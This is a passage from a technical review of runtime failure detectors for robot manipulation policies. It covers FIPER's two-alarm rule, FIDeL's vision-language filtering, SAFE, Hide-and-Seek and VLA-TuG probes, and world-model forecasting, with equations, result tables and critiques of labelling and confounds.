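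Most scores became less accurate in the changed conditions when their thresholds had been set in familiar ones. In some cases they flagged nearly every rollout, so the true-negative rate was close to zero. The same kind of threshold worked well in simulation, even after the researchers raised the camera by 10 cm partway through a rollout. They report that the real-robot policies were more sensitive to the changes than the simulated policies were to the camera shift.

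Xu and colleagues reply that in many of the flagged successes, the robot finished the task but moved slowly or jerkily, and they suggest that such rollouts should perhaps count as failures. This is reasonable if an operator cares about the quality of the movement. It would be more convincing if someone had graded the rollouts without seeing the scores, because otherwise almost any false alarm could be reclassified as a correct one. The policies also rarely succeeded in these conditions, and the hardware tests used only 50 rollouts, so a true-negative rate near zero may reflect only a few successes.

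Calibrating separately for each condition reduces the false alarms, but it requires successful rollouts in every new condition. Someone also has to notice that the conditions have changed, which is easy with a new towel colour but harder with gradual changes in lighting or camera position.

### Requiring two alarms

FIPER stops the robot only when both an embedding alarm and an action alarm go off, so that harmless novelty alone does not trigger a stop. If the scene is new but the sampled plans still agree, the rollout continues.

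The action score, action-chunk entropy (ACE), measures how widely the sampled plans scatter. At each step, the program samples a batch of action chunks. For each future time step, it sorts the planned gripper positions into bins along each axis and computes the entropy of the bin counts, then adds up the entropies over the chunk.

Römer and colleagues measure uncertainty with entropy because variance can be high when a policy has several good options. If half of the samples go to $-1$ and half to $+1$, perhaps to pass an obstacle on either side, the variance is 1 and the entropy is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. If the samples scatter evenly over ten bins between $-1$ and $+1$, they show no clear choice, yet the variance falls to about 0.33, while the entropy rises to $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$.

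The next table compares requiring both alarms with accepting either one, averaged over the five tasks and over false-alarm targets from 1% to 10%. The constant threshold and the time-varying conformal band both guarantee the false-alarm rate in familiar conditions. The simple time-varying threshold, which takes a separate quantile at each time step, does not.

| Threshold | Both required: TPR / TNR | Either suffices: TPR / TNR |
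|---|---|---|
| Simple time-varying | 0.91 / 0.65 | 1.00 / 0.05 |
| Conformal band | 0.72 / 0.84 | 0.98 / 0.18 |
| Constant | 0.59 / 0.87 | 0.93 / 0.43 |

With the simple time-varying threshold, requiring both alarms misses 9% of failures but flags only 35% of successes, compared with 95% when either alarm is enough. If 20% of rollouts fail, about 39% of alarms are correct when both are required. When either is enough, only 21% are correct, barely more than the 20% expected from stopping rollouts at random.

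The other two thresholds also gave more false alarms than their targets, which averaged 5.5%. If an alarm from either score counts, two scores that each meet this target should together flag at most about 11% of successes. In the tests, they flagged 82% with the conformal band and 57% with the constant threshold. Much of this difference is probably due to the unfamiliar conditions, because the guarantee does not cover them. Using the same rollouts to train RND-OE and set its threshold may also have contributed.

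Combining the scores helped mostly on the two real tasks. It raised balanced accuracy from 82% with ACE alone to 85% on folding a rope into a pretzel, and from 80% to 96% on pushing a chair. On the three simulated tasks, it gained at most one point. The combined alarm comes later, on average after 30% of the maximum rollout length, compared with 25% for ACE alone and 18% for RND-OE alone.

Requiring both alarms does not help detect failures in familiar conditions if the policy's samples agree. A robot that misses a grasp and then carries out the placing motion with an empty gripper may trigger only the embedding alarm, or neither. Römer and colleagues recommend treating either alarm as sufficient when a failure could hurt people or damage expensive objects.

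### Later work from the same group

Römer and several colleagues returned to the problem in June 2026 with *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*. They argue that for policies trained on many tasks, unfamiliar input alone is not a reliable sign of failure. Their tests included simulated scenes with altered layouts and camera viewpoints, and real scenes with new background objects such as fruit or a pan.

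The project's score measures how much the velocities of an ensemble of policies disagree. It left 81% of successful rollouts unflagged, compared with 58% for logpZO and 54% for RND-OE. Its balanced accuracy was 72%, eight points above logpZO's. These averages imply that it detected about 63% of failures and logpZO about 70%. The new score was more accurate than logpZO because it raised fewer false alarms, even though it missed more failures.

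The Technical University of Munich's November 2026 announcement, *"Self-reflective" robot recognizes its limitations*, describes a robot that stops when it is unsure and waits for help. The researchers retrain the robot's VLA on the situations in which it was uncertain. According to Römer, this reduces the training required by up to 20%. Each new skill gets its own adapter, a small addition to the network, so that learning it does not degrade older skills. This work is not a successor to FIPER. The announcement describes no new failure predictor and gives no detection or false-alarm rates.

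WATTBA's Dutch news report *Robot van TU München stopt bij twijfel en leert nieuwe taken* (2026) identifies the system as CLARE and describes failure prediction as separate work by the same team. *CLARE* (2026) is a method for adding and selecting adapters, and cites FIPER as earlier work. The velocity-disagreement score is the closest to a successor. The same project also uses it to choose which new demonstrations to collect, which resembles the targeted retraining in the announcement.

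*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a system that retrieves similar demonstrations to guide a VLA. To decide when the robot should ask for help, it uses a predictor of uncertainty trained on the VLA's internal representations. This predictor gave a better trade-off between task success and the number of requests for help than action entropy or novelty, measured as a distance between image features.

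### Filtering harmless anomalies with a vision-language model

A detector can use a vision-language model, instead of the policy's actions, to determine whether an anomaly matters. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) describes FIDeL, a system that finds anomalies by comparing camera images with stored demonstrations, then uses a vision-language model to discard the harmless ones.

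FIDeL takes its features from a standard image encoder, either ResNet-18 or DINOv2, rather than from the policy's own embeddings. The encoder divides each image into patches and computes a feature vector for each patch. There are at most a few dozen demonstrations. FIDeL uses half of them to compute the mean $\mu_{t,p}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{t,p}$ of the features at time step $t$ and patch $p$, and the other half to set the thresholds.

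At runtime, the program looks for the stored time step whose patches best match the current image:

$$D = \min_t\,\min_\gamma \sum_{p,q} \gamma_{pq}\; c\big(\phi_q;\, \mu_{t,p}, \sigma_{t,p}\big)$$

Here $\phi_q$ is the feature vector of patch $q$ in the current image, and $c$ is its distance to a stored patch, with each feature divided by its standard deviation. The matching $\gamma$ determines how much of each current patch's weight goes to each stored patch, and every patch has the same total weight. Finding the matching with the smallest total weighted distance is an optimal transport problem, which a fast algorithm solves approximately.

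FIDeL matches patches by optimal transport, which makes it tolerant of small shifts. Suppose a stored image has a cup in the left patch and bare table in the right, and the current image has them swapped. If the distance between patches is 4 when their contents differ and 0 when they are the same, comparing the images position by position gives an average distance of 4. Optimal transport gives 0 because it pairs the cup with the cup and the table with the table. Real patch features also reflect their surroundings, so the distance would not be exactly zero, but a misplaced object may still look normal.

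The search over time steps lets the robot work faster or slower than the demonstrator. But a frozen arm can keep matching the same stored moment indefinitely, so its score stays low. Rolland and colleagues acknowledge that this tolerance of shifts in position and timing can hide small errors and actions done in the wrong order, such as button presses.

Each patch and time step has its own conformal threshold. FIDeL flags an anomaly when the share of patches above their thresholds exceeds a percentage set by the user. It then gives Qwen 2.5-7b, a vision-language model, four inputs: a description of the task, the matching demonstration image, the current image, and a heatmap of the most unusual patches. The model has to identify the anomaly and classify it as harmless or as a failure.

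Rolland and colleagues tested the system on BotFails, a new dataset of ten household and industrial tasks that people performed by remote control. The dataset includes harmless anomalies, such as a person walking past in the background, and failures, such as spilling a cup. They also tested the system on a soldering task that a learned policy performed on its own, where stray screws on the workbench were harmless and dropping the soldering iron was a failure.

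For detecting anomalies of any kind in individual frames, the ROC-AUCs were:

| Score | BotFails | Soldering |
|---|---|---|
| FIDeL, without the filter | 71% | 87% |
| logpZO | 65% | 83% |
| logpO | 58% | 76% |
| Autoencoder reconstruction error | 50% | 81% |

The reconstruction error was no better than guessing on BotFails, where the anomalies were more varied.

The researchers then counted harmless anomalies as normal, so that only failures should raise an alarm. On the soldering task, the true-negative rate of the unfiltered score fell by 23%. The filter recovered part of this loss, and the full system reached a true-positive rate of 85.8% and a true-negative rate of 74.8%. On BotFails, FIDeL was 17 percentage points more accurate at detecting failures than existing methods, but this gain came from both the different anomaly score and the filter. FAIL-Detect raised too many alarms on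 harmless changes. Sentinel, which combines Agia and colleagues' action-consistency score with a vision-language model, tended to classify frames as normal.

These rates are for individual frames, so they are not comparable with FIPER's rates for whole rollouts. A TNR of 74.8% means that about a quarter of frames without a failure raise an alarm. If errors were independent, about 5% of ten-frame sequences without a failure would raise no alarm. Errors in neighbouring frames usually occur together, so the true share is probably higher, but a robot that stopped at the first flagged frame would still stop often.

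The filter can only remove alarms, so it cannot recover a failure that the anomaly score missed. In the soldering test, it also wrongly dismissed a few real failures. The vision-language model takes substantial computation. FIDeL runs the model only after detecting an anomaly, but a scene with many harmless changes would make it run the model often and slow the monitoring down.

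## Probes trained on successes and failures

A probe is a small classifier that an engineer trains on a frozen policy's embeddings to predict failure. It learns from failed rollouts as well as successful ones, so it can estimate the likelihood ratio $\Lambda(e)$, which a one-class score cannot. If both classes carry equal weight in training, the best possible output for an embedding $e$ is

$$p(e) = \frac{p(e \mid \text{failure})}{p(e \mid \text{failure}) + p(e \mid \text{success})} = \frac{\Lambda(e)}{1+\Lambda(e)}$$

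This rises with $\Lambda(e)$, so an ideal probe ranks embeddings in the best possible order. Real probes are trained on a few hundred rollouts, and each rollout's label usually records only whether it failed, not when.

### SAFE: one probe for many tasks

Qiao Gu and colleagues published *SAFE* in June 2025, and later studies of VLA probes usually compare their results with it. SAFE uses a single probe for all tasks, whereas most earlier failure classifiers had to be trained separately for each one. The researchers also tested it on tasks that had no rollouts in the training data. The probe takes the policy's final-layer embedding as input. The researchers built two versions of it and used only one or two layers to limit overfitting.

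SAFE-MLP applies a two-layer network $g$ with 256 hidden units to each embedding separately. A sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1, and the failure score is the running total:

$$s_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \sigma(g(e_\tau))$$

After $t$ steps the total lies between 0 and $t$. Training pushes it towards $t$ on failed rollouts ($y_i = 1$) and towards 0 on successful ones ($y_i = 0$), with an L1 loss, which adds up absolute distances from the target:

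$$L_{\text{MLP}} = \sum_i \Big[\, y_i \sum_t (t - s_t) + (1-y_i)\sum_t s_t \Big]$$

Suppose the network outputs 0.3 at every step of a healthy rollout and 0.7 at every step of a failing one, and the detector raises an alarm when the running total reaches 15. The failing rollout triggers the alarm after 22 steps, but the healthy one also triggers a false alarm if it lasts 50 steps. SAFE instead uses a threshold that rises over time, built around the average running total of successful rollouts.

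A running total reacts slowly to a late mistake. If the threshold stays 5 above the healthy average, and the output jumps from 0.3 to 0.7 when the robot drops an object, the total rises only 0.4 per step faster than the average and takes 13 steps to trigger an alarm. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* reports that on unseen LIBERO tasks with OpenVLA, SAFE-MLP's correct alarms came, on average, 27% of the rollout's length after the annotated failure onset.

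SAFE-LSTM uses a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes the embeddings in order and carries a memory from step to step. It has one layer with 256 units, and its score stays between 0 and 1 because it does not accumulate. Its loss is the binary cross-entropy:

$$L_{\text{LSTM}} = -\sum_i \sum_t \Big[\, y_i \log s_t + (1-y_i)\log(1-s_t) \Big]$$

The formula printed in *SAFE* lacks the minus sign, without which training would push every score the wrong way.

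The two losses treat ambiguous embeddings differently. If a fraction $q$ of the training weight at an embedding is labeled "failure", cross-entropy is lowest when the output is $q$. The L1 loss is lowest when the output is 1 if $q$ is above one half, and 0 if $q$ is below. The L1 loss also gives the most weight to early steps, because each output counts toward the total at its own step and at every later step. In a rollout of 50 steps, the first output counts 50 times and the last counts once.

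Both versions weight each class by the inverse of its frequency. On LIBERO-10, a suite of ten long tasks, $\pi_0$ succeeded in 85% of rollouts, so a failed rollout would count nearly six times as much as a successful one. Without this weighting, a probe could get a low loss there by predicting success every time. A penalty on large network weights limits overfitting. Training makes 1,000 passes through the data and usually takes less than a minute on one graphics card.

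### The failure zone

The researchers designed SAFE after plotting embeddings with t-SNE, which places similar vectors close together on a two-dimensional map and had no information about outcomes. For $\pi_0$-FAST, a variant of $\pi_0$ that outputs actions as tokens, the embeddings of failing robots fell in the same region of the map even when they came from different LIBERO-10 tasks. *SAFE* calls this region the "failure zone". In one rollout, the embeddings stayed outside the zone until the robot dropped a pot, then entered it. The map for $\pi_0$ had a similar zone.

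The zone may exist because failures produce similar camera images in every task. When $\pi_0$-FAST fails on LIBERO, its actions usually become unstable, and the arm ends up in a strange position outside the camera's view.

OpenVLA's failures, mostly freezing or shaking partway through a task, formed small separate clusters instead of a common zone. SAFE-MLP still reached a ROC-AUC of 73% on unseen tasks with OpenVLA, so a probe can predict failures without a common zone. On a real Franka arm with $\pi_0$-FAST, successful and failed rollouts overlapped on the map, and the ROC-AUC on unseen tasks was only 64%. The researchers suggest that the 13 real tasks were too diverse for their failures to have a common meaning.

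The LIBERO maps also confound failure with elapsed time. The simulator ends a rollout as soon as the robot succeeds, so failed rollouts run to the time limit and successful ones end sooner. The maps colour the steps of failed rollouts by time, and the late steps stand out. Some of these steps occur at times that few or no successful rollouts reached, so the zone may partly reflect how long the robot has been running.

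### One label for a whole rollout

SAFE labels every step of a failed rollout as failing. If a robot grasps a carrot correctly and then drops it beside the bowl, the approach and the grasp are labeled as failing too. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* used GPT-5.2 to annotate when failures began in LIBERO-10 videos. On average, they began 40% of the way through OpenVLA's failed rollouts and 48% of the way through those of $\pi_0$, and SAFE's method would mislabel the steps before that point.

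These labels are wrong for a score meant to alert an operator that the robot is failing now, but correct for one meant to estimate the chance that the rollout will eventually fail. Even then, a single label gives little information about that chance at an early step.

If a probe is trained with cross-entropy and equal class weights, and nothing in the starting scene predicts the outcome, its best output at the first step is 0.5, because half of the weight carries each label. Later, when half of the failed rollouts have gone wrong, the steps that still look healthy have a weight of 0.5 from failures and 1 from successes, so the best output for them is $0.5/1.5 = 0.33$. A step that shows an obvious, lasting mistake occurs only in failed rollouts, so its best output is 1. With enough data, the probe would thus rank these steps correctly despite the coarse labels.

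In reinforcement learning, the value of a state is the reward a policy can expect from then on. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the value is the probability of success, and a probe trained with whole-rollout labels estimates one minus this value. The class weights change the scale, so an output of 0.5 corresponds to the policy's average failure rate. Before these probes, *Asking for Help* (Gokmen, Ho and Khansari, 2023) used a learned value function to predict the failures of policies trained by behavioural cloning, a basic form of imitation learning.

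Coarse labels do more damage when data are scarce. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* used 210 training rollouts in its LIBERO-10 experiments. All the steps of a rollout share a background, and the early steps also share an object layout. The robot's behaviour in these early steps is indistinguishable between failed and successful rollouts. A probe can still lower its training loss on these steps by memorising the scene, but this does not help with new rollouts.

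### Hide-and-Seek: finding the steps that indicate failure

Hide-and-Seek, from May 2026, keeps the whole-rollout labels but does not apply them to every step. It assumes only that a failed rollout contains at least one step that looks worse than anything in a successful rollout. The detector is a single-layer LSTM that outputs a score between 0 and 1. For each pair of a failed and a successful rollout, it compares their highest scores:

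$$L_{\text{inter}} = \max\Big(0,\; m_r - \max_t s_t^{\text{fail}} + \max_t s_t^{\text{succ}}\Big)$$

The margin $m_r$ is 1, so the loss reaches zero only if the failed rollout peaks at 1 and the successful one never rises above 0. This objective fits the alarm rule, which flags a rollout if its highest score crosses a constant threshold.

A second loss shapes the scores within each failed rollout. The program takes the step with the largest jump in score as the estimated failure onset. It then requires the average score from that step onwards to exceed the earlier average by a margin $m_o$:

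$$L_{\text{intra}} = \max\big(0,\; m_o - \bar{s}_{\text{after}} + \bar{s}_{\text{before}}\big)$$

Suppose a failed rollout has scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8, and a successful one peaks at 0.3. The first loss is $1 - 0.8 + 0.3 = 0.5$. Training on this loss raises the 0.8 and lowers the 0.3, but doesn't directly raise the failed rollout's early scores. The largest jump in the failed rollout is at the fourth step. Its scores average 0.17 before that step and 0.75 from that step on. The difference is 0.58, so with a margin of 0.5 the second loss is zero.

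The estimated onset means little until the scores have begun to separate, so the first 50 of 300 training passes use only the first loss. Most of the benefit comes from this loss, which compares peaks. On LIBERO-10, averaged over seen and unseen tasks, the first loss alone gave a balanced accuracy of 83% with OpenVLA and 86% with $\pi_0$. The second alone gave 58% and 60%, and the two together gave 84% and 89%.

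The next table compares the balanced accuracy of Hide-and-Seek with that of SAFE-MLP, averaged over false-alarm targets of 15, 20 and 25%.

| Policy and tasks | Seen tasks: Hide-and-Seek / SAFE-MLP | Unseen tasks: Hide-and-Seek / SAFE-MLP |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 85% / 82% | 83% / 78% |
| $\pi_0$, LIBERO-10 | 89% / 87% | 89% / 80% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, VLABench (simulated) | 86% / 79% | 71% / 64% |
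| $\pi_{0.5}$, real arm with cubes | 97% / 99% | 91% / 80% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, real arm with kitchen objects | 97% / 78% | 97% / 88% |

Hide-and-Seek's advantage was larger on unseen tasks in four of the five settings, which fits the idea that whole-rollout labels encourage memorising. The real-robot figures are uncertain because each split had only one unseen task with 40 rollouts.

To isolate the effect of the labels, the researchers trained their own detector with every step given its rollout's label. Balanced accuracy fell by 19 points with both policies, to about 65% with OpenVLA and 70% with $\pi_0$. This drop probably overstates how much coarse labels reduce accuracy. SAFE-MLP uses the same labels, and its average over seen and unseen tasks was 80% with OpenVLA and 84% with $\pi_0$. A detector with well-chosen settings can evidently avoid much of the loss.

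The estimated and annotated onsets were close on average, at 42% and 40% of the rollout's length for OpenVLA and 47% and 48% for $\pi_0$, though they may not match in individual rollouts. Training with the annotated onsets instead gave similar accuracy, so better onset labels would probably not help this method much. The annotations seem reasonable, since four raters who saw GPT-5.2's onset marked in 76 videos accepted it in 91% of their ratings. The raters might have agreed less if they had first marked the onsets themselves.

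Hide-and-Seek also raised its alarms earlier than SAFE-MLP. For the failures it detected, its alarms came on average 2 to 8% of the rollout's length before the annotated onset.

### VLA-TuG: training on the steps before the onset

VLA-TuG, which Podolinsky and colleagues introduced in November 2026, is designed to raise an alarm before the mistake happens. It uses annotated onsets in training and leaves out the steps after them. The researchers argue that those steps teach a probe what a failed rollout looks like, which doesn't help it predict one.

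They compared four schemes for labeling a failed rollout. All four label every step of a successful rollout as healthy. The last column shows each scheme applied to a 30-step failed rollout with its onset at step 20 and a 6-step window.

| Scheme | Labelled failing | Labelled healthy | Left out of training | Failing steps in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-onset (VLA-TuG) | Every step up to the onset | None | Every step after the onset | 1–20 |
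| Onset | The window before the onset, and the onset | Earlier steps | Every step after the onset | 14–20 |
| Post-onset | The window before the onset, and everything later | Earlier steps | None | 14–30 |
| Trajectory (as in SAFE) | Every step | None | None | 1–30 |

The probe is an LSTM with 256 units that takes in the 6,144-number embedding. Three small networks, each with one hidden layer of 64 units, use the LSTM's output. The first computes the failure score, and the second predicts which of ten types of failure is coming, such as a failed grasp or a wrong object. The third is trained to match CLIP's text embedding of the robot's current action, such as "reaching for mug". CLIP is a model that represents images and text in a shared space. The whole probe has 6.6 million parameters and trains in about seven seconds.

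The published dataset has 3,180 simulated episodes, 1,537 of which failed, with about 289,000 embeddings. It contains 500 LIBERO-10 episodes each from $\pi_{0.5}$ and GR00T, and 2,180 LIBERO-X episodes from GR00T. Google's Gemini model labeled the type of failure in each failed episode and estimated its onset from video, then refined this estimate on a slowed clip. It also described the action in every three-second window. The release does not include the 399 real-robot rollouts.

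In the ablation in Appendix D.4, the researchers train the same probe with each labelling scheme. They evaluate it with the early-detection measure they used to test distance scores. Random scores would average at most 20% on this measure. The last column shows the average over the seen tasks of the three LIBERO-X splits.

| Scheme | LIBERO-10, $\pi_{0.5}$, unseen | LIBERO-10, GR00T, unseen | LIBERO-X, new tasks | LIBERO-X, new combinations | LIBERO-X, new skills | LIBERO-X, seen |
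|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-onset | 48% | 47% | 40% | 47% | 39% | 68% |
| Onset | 45% | 40% | 40% | 37% | 26% | 48% |
| Post-onset | 50% | 42% | 31% | 25% | 17% | 28% |
| Trajectory | 52% | 44% | 38% | 31% | 22% | 50% |

On LIBERO-X, the pre-onset labels gave the best result in every column, with the largest relative gain on new skills. On unseen LIBERO-10 tasks, the differences were smaller than the variation between splits. As with Hide-and-Seek, the ablation may exaggerate the effect of the labels, because with trajectory labels this probe reached only 22% on new skills, while SAFE-LSTM reached 30%.

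The two studies seem to conflict on which steps add noise. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* treats the early healthy steps as the noise and shows that labelling them healthy separates the two classes more clearly on a t-SNE map. The post-onset scheme relabels steps in nearly the same way, but it did worst in VLA-TuG's LIBERO-X tests.

The likely reason is that the studies score alarms differently. Hide-and-Seek's balanced accuracy counts an alarm at any time during a failed rollout, even after the failure is visible, while VLA-TuG's measure counts only alarms up to the onset. A probe that has learned to call everything healthy until shortly before the onset will usually raise the alarm too late. An operator who wants to stop a robot that is already stuck needs a probe trained on different labels from one who wants to prevent the mistake. Podolinsky and colleagues did not use Hide-and-Seek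 as a baseline, so there is no direct comparison on either measure.

VLA-TuG also has the labelling problem. In the 30-step example, it labels step 1 as failing, when the robot has barely moved. Almost all of its failing examples come from before the mistake is apparent, so the probe has to detect whatever precedes failure, which may be an unsteady approach or a difficult scene. On LIBERO-10, for example, the main camera was obstructed in half of the episodes, and the probe could predict many failures from the first image by detecting the obstruction.

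In the ablation, the networks for failure type and action description did not consistently improve detection. On unseen LIBERO-X tasks, the probe classified the failure type correctly at its first alarm in 20 to 26% of cases, averaged over seven merged types, compared with 14% for guessing. Moving every onset one or two seconds later did not change VLA-TuG's rank among the methods on LIBERO-X, so errors of that size in Gemini's timing would not alter the comparison there.

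### What a probe may be reading

A probe learns any feature that separates the failed rollouts in its training data from the successful ones. Such features could include elapsed time, which task the robot is doing, its progress through the task and how the scene looks, as well as failure itself. Even when a probe has a high ROC-AUC, finding out which of these it learned requires further controls.

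On LIBERO, a score that only counted steps would separate failed from successful rollouts perfectly, because only failures run to the time limit. SAFE-MLP is especially prone to this problem because its score is a running total. If the network outputs 0.3 at every step of every rollout, a success that ends after 40 steps finishes at 12 and a failure that runs for 60 steps finishes at 18. *SAFE* therefore cuts all rollouts of a task to the length of the shortest one for its ROC-AUC comparison on LIBERO, although a failure that begins after the cut still counts as a miss. In the paper's other simulated benchmark and on the real robot, successful and failed rollouts of a task already had the same length.

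The *VLA-FAIL* tests also ran every rollout to its full time limit. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* describes no such control for its LIBERO results, and neither that study nor Podolinsky and colleagues include a step counter as a baseline. VLA-TuG's measure partly controls for rollout length by ignoring alarms after the onset, so a detector gets no credit for alarms during a failed rollout's extra running time. Hide-and-Seek's LSTM receives only the last 16 windows of embeddings, which cover 64 steps for OpenVLA, so it can't count the steps in a long rollout, though the embeddings themselves might still indicate how much time has passed.

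Even when rollouts have equal lengths, a probe can score well by recognising the task. Suppose one task fails in 80% of rollouts and another in 20%, with 100 rollouts of each. If a probe scores each rollout by its task's failure rate, its ROC-AUC is 50% within each task but 80% when the rollouts are pooled. In *SAFE*, a probe for $\pi_0$-FAST on LIBERO flagged 40% of the failures after the first step, with a false-alarm target of 15%. At that point, the signal has to come from the starting scene, the instruction or the policy's first plan. It could reflect the difficulty of the particular layout, or only how often the task fails.

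An engineer can test for this by computing the ROC-AUC separately for each task, or by collecting equal numbers of successes and failures per task. They can also shuffle the outcomes within each task and retrain the probe, which can then learn only the tasks' failure rates. The real-robot data in *SAFE* have 30 successes and 30 failures for each of the 13 tasks. SAFE-MLP's ROC-AUC on seen tasks in these data was 87%, so it must have used something other than the task's failure rate or the rollout's length.

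The most common control is testing on unseen tasks, which SAFE, Hide-and-Seek and VLA-TuG all do. A probe cannot use memorised failure rates on a task that is missing from its training data. But counting steps works on any task, so this control does not replace making episodes equal in length. General signs of difficulty, such as clutter, may also carry over to new tasks.

Progress is harder to separate from failure. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, trained a linear probe on successful demonstrations alone to estimate the share of the task that remains, $1 - t/T$, from the activations of $\pi_{0.5}$. Here $T$ is the length of the demonstration. Their failure score is the estimate $\hat{\zeta}$ minus the share that should remain by now, given the average length $\mu_T$ of a successful demonstration:

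$$s_t = \hat{\zeta}_t - \left(1 - \frac{t}{\mu_T}\right)$$

If successes take 100 steps on average and a robot gets stuck at step 40 with 60% of the task remaining, the score rises from 0 at step 40 to 0.3 at step 70. Bhardwaj and colleagues report a ROC-AUC of 79% on six simulated tasks and 78% on six real ones. A linear function of the activations can thus estimate progress, so a probe trained on failures could use the same information.

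This is not necessarily a flaw, because a robot that makes no progress is often failing. It becomes a problem if the probe gives a high score to a phase of the task in which many training rollouts failed, even when the current attempt is going well. The progress score also includes elapsed time by design. If $\hat{\zeta}$ never changed, the score would be a step counter, so an engineer should compare the score with a step counter on rollouts of equal length.

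A stricter control would match steps from successful and failed rollouts by task, elapsed time and estimated progress, then check whether the probe still separates the two groups. No one has run this test on SAFE, Hide-and-Seek or VLA-TuG. It would need many rollouts, because few steps match on all three.

An engineer can make a probe depend less on a scene's appearance or an instruction's wording by varying these while keeping the task the same. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) added irrelevant objects to LIBERO scenes or paraphrased the instructions, reran the policy, and used the new rollouts to retrain and recalibrate a probe like SAFE. On a real arm, they also changed backgrounds and object positions.

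The added rollouts raised the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, in all four combinations of policy and setting. For $\pi_0$, it rose from 0.71 to 0.75 in simulation and from 0.41 to 0.54 on the real arm. Raising an alarm on every real-arm rollout would have scored 0.73, so the improved probe was still of little use there. The experiment does not isolate how much a probe's score depends on appearance. The added rollouts also made the training set larger, which may account for part of the gain, and the policy acted anew in each altered scene, so the outcome could change too.

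Hide-and-Seek used failure scores from its probe to improve the policy. At each decision, the researchers sampled several action chunks from $\pi_0$ and executed the one with the lowest score. This raised the success rate on LIBERO-10 from 83.4% to 87.4%. The candidates at each decision shared the same task, scene and elapsed time, so a score that depended only on these could not have distinguished them. The improvement therefore suggests that the probe responds to the planned movement itself, but the gain is small and the paper gives no error bars.

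## Forecasting failure with a learned world model

A probe estimates the risk of failure only from the embeddings computed so far. A world model is a neural network that predicts future observations from current ones and, usually, the robot's planned actions. A latent world model predicts embeddings instead of full images. If the forecast is accurate enough, a failure score based on it could rise before the gripper closes on a bad grasp.

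An encoder $E$ turns the observation $o_t$ into an embedding. A dynamics model $f$ then predicts the next embedding from that one and the planned action $a_t$, and each prediction becomes the input for the next:

$$z_t = E(o_t), \qquad \hat z_{t+1} = f(z_t, a_t), \qquad \hat z_{t+2} = f(\hat z_{t+1}, a_{t+1}), \;\dots$$

Training the dynamics model requires no failure labels, because the next observation in each recording is the target. The planned actions come from the policy's action chunk. The encoder is usually part of the world model, so most of these detectors use different embeddings from the policy's.

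Detectors use the forecast in two ways. Some apply a failure classifier or a novelty score to the predicted embeddings before the robot carries out the actions, which can give advance warning, but only if the forecast is accurate. Others compare the forecast with the actual outcome and treat a large mismatch as a sign of failure, so they can raise an alarm only after something unexpected has happened.

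### How forecast errors grow

Each step of a forecast adds a new error and carries the old one forward. If a single step adds an error of at most $\varepsilon$, and the dynamics model magnifies differences in its input by at most a factor $L$, the error after $n$ steps is at most

$$e_n = L\,e_{n-1} + \varepsilon = \varepsilon\,\frac{L^n-1}{L-1}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $L = 1.2$, the limit is 0.1 after one step, $1.2 \times 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.22$ after two, and about 2.6 after ten.

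| Steps ahead | $L = 0.8$ | $L = 1$ | $L = 1.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 0.49 | 2.0 | 18.7 |

These are worst cases, since real errors partly cancel. The factor is below 1 when different starting points lead to the same result, as when an object settles into a bowl. It is above 1 when a small difference changes the result, as when a finger either catches the edge of a cup or just misses it. Many failures begin at such moments, so forecasts are probably least reliable when they are most needed for detecting failures.

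The growth in error also limits how far ahead a detector can usefully forecast. If the embeddings of success and failure are 2 apart, a forecast with an error below 1 is still closer to the correct one. With $L = 1.2$, the error stays below 1 over five steps but may exceed it over ten.

### Scoring imagined futures

*Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning* (Liu, Dass and colleagues, 2023) trains a policy, a dynamics model and a failure classifier on the same embeddings. The policy can therefore choose an action for a predicted embedding, and the dynamics model can predict the result of that action. The dynamics model is a conditional VAE, so it can generate different futures from one starting point. At each step, the program generates 200 futures of ten steps each and averages the failure classifier's scores for them.

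Two tests use these futures. The first measures their distance to the nearest demonstration embeddings. If the distance is low, the second, a classifier, estimates the chance of failure. The researchers trained it on moments when a person took over from the robot. They labelled the steps just before each takeover as failures, so they did not have to let the robot fail. The program requests help when the average failure score exceeds 0.6 at 5 of the last 10 steps.

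Averaging the classifier's scores over the predicted futures can hide an unlikely failure. If the classifier gives 0.95 to 30% of the futures and 0.05 to the rest, the average is 0.32, well below the threshold.

After three rounds of deployment and retraining, the robot and its human helper together succeeded in 100% of attempts at a simulated nut-assembly task and 92.5% of attempts at packing real coffee pods. With ThriftyDAgger, an earlier method that asks for help based on a learned risk estimate and disagreement between policies, the rates were 88% and 57.5%. The researchers kept the number of human interventions similar for both methods. They also ran the system without the novelty test and without the classifier, but not without the forecast, so it is unclear how much the forecast contributed.

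*Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extended this to groups of robots with many tasks. All tasks share one frozen world model, and each has its own failure classifier and a PCA-kmeans distance. The shared model's forecasts were more accurate than those of models trained on single tasks. For placing a mug in a coffee machine, its mean squared error was 0.00018, compared with 0.00044 for the single-task model. With human help, the robots succeeded in over 95% of attempts. But the dynamics model receives only past embeddings and no planned actions, so it predicts what usually happens next and cannot compare one plan with another.

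*Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) restores the planned actions as an input. It freezes the encoder of V-JEPA 2, a video model pretrained at internet scale, and trains a new dynamics model on robot rollouts. At each policy call, the dynamics model takes eight recent frames and the planned action chunk and predicts the next embeddings. A small transformer then turns the sequence of predictions so far into a failure score. As in SAFE, the transformer learns from whole-rollout labels.

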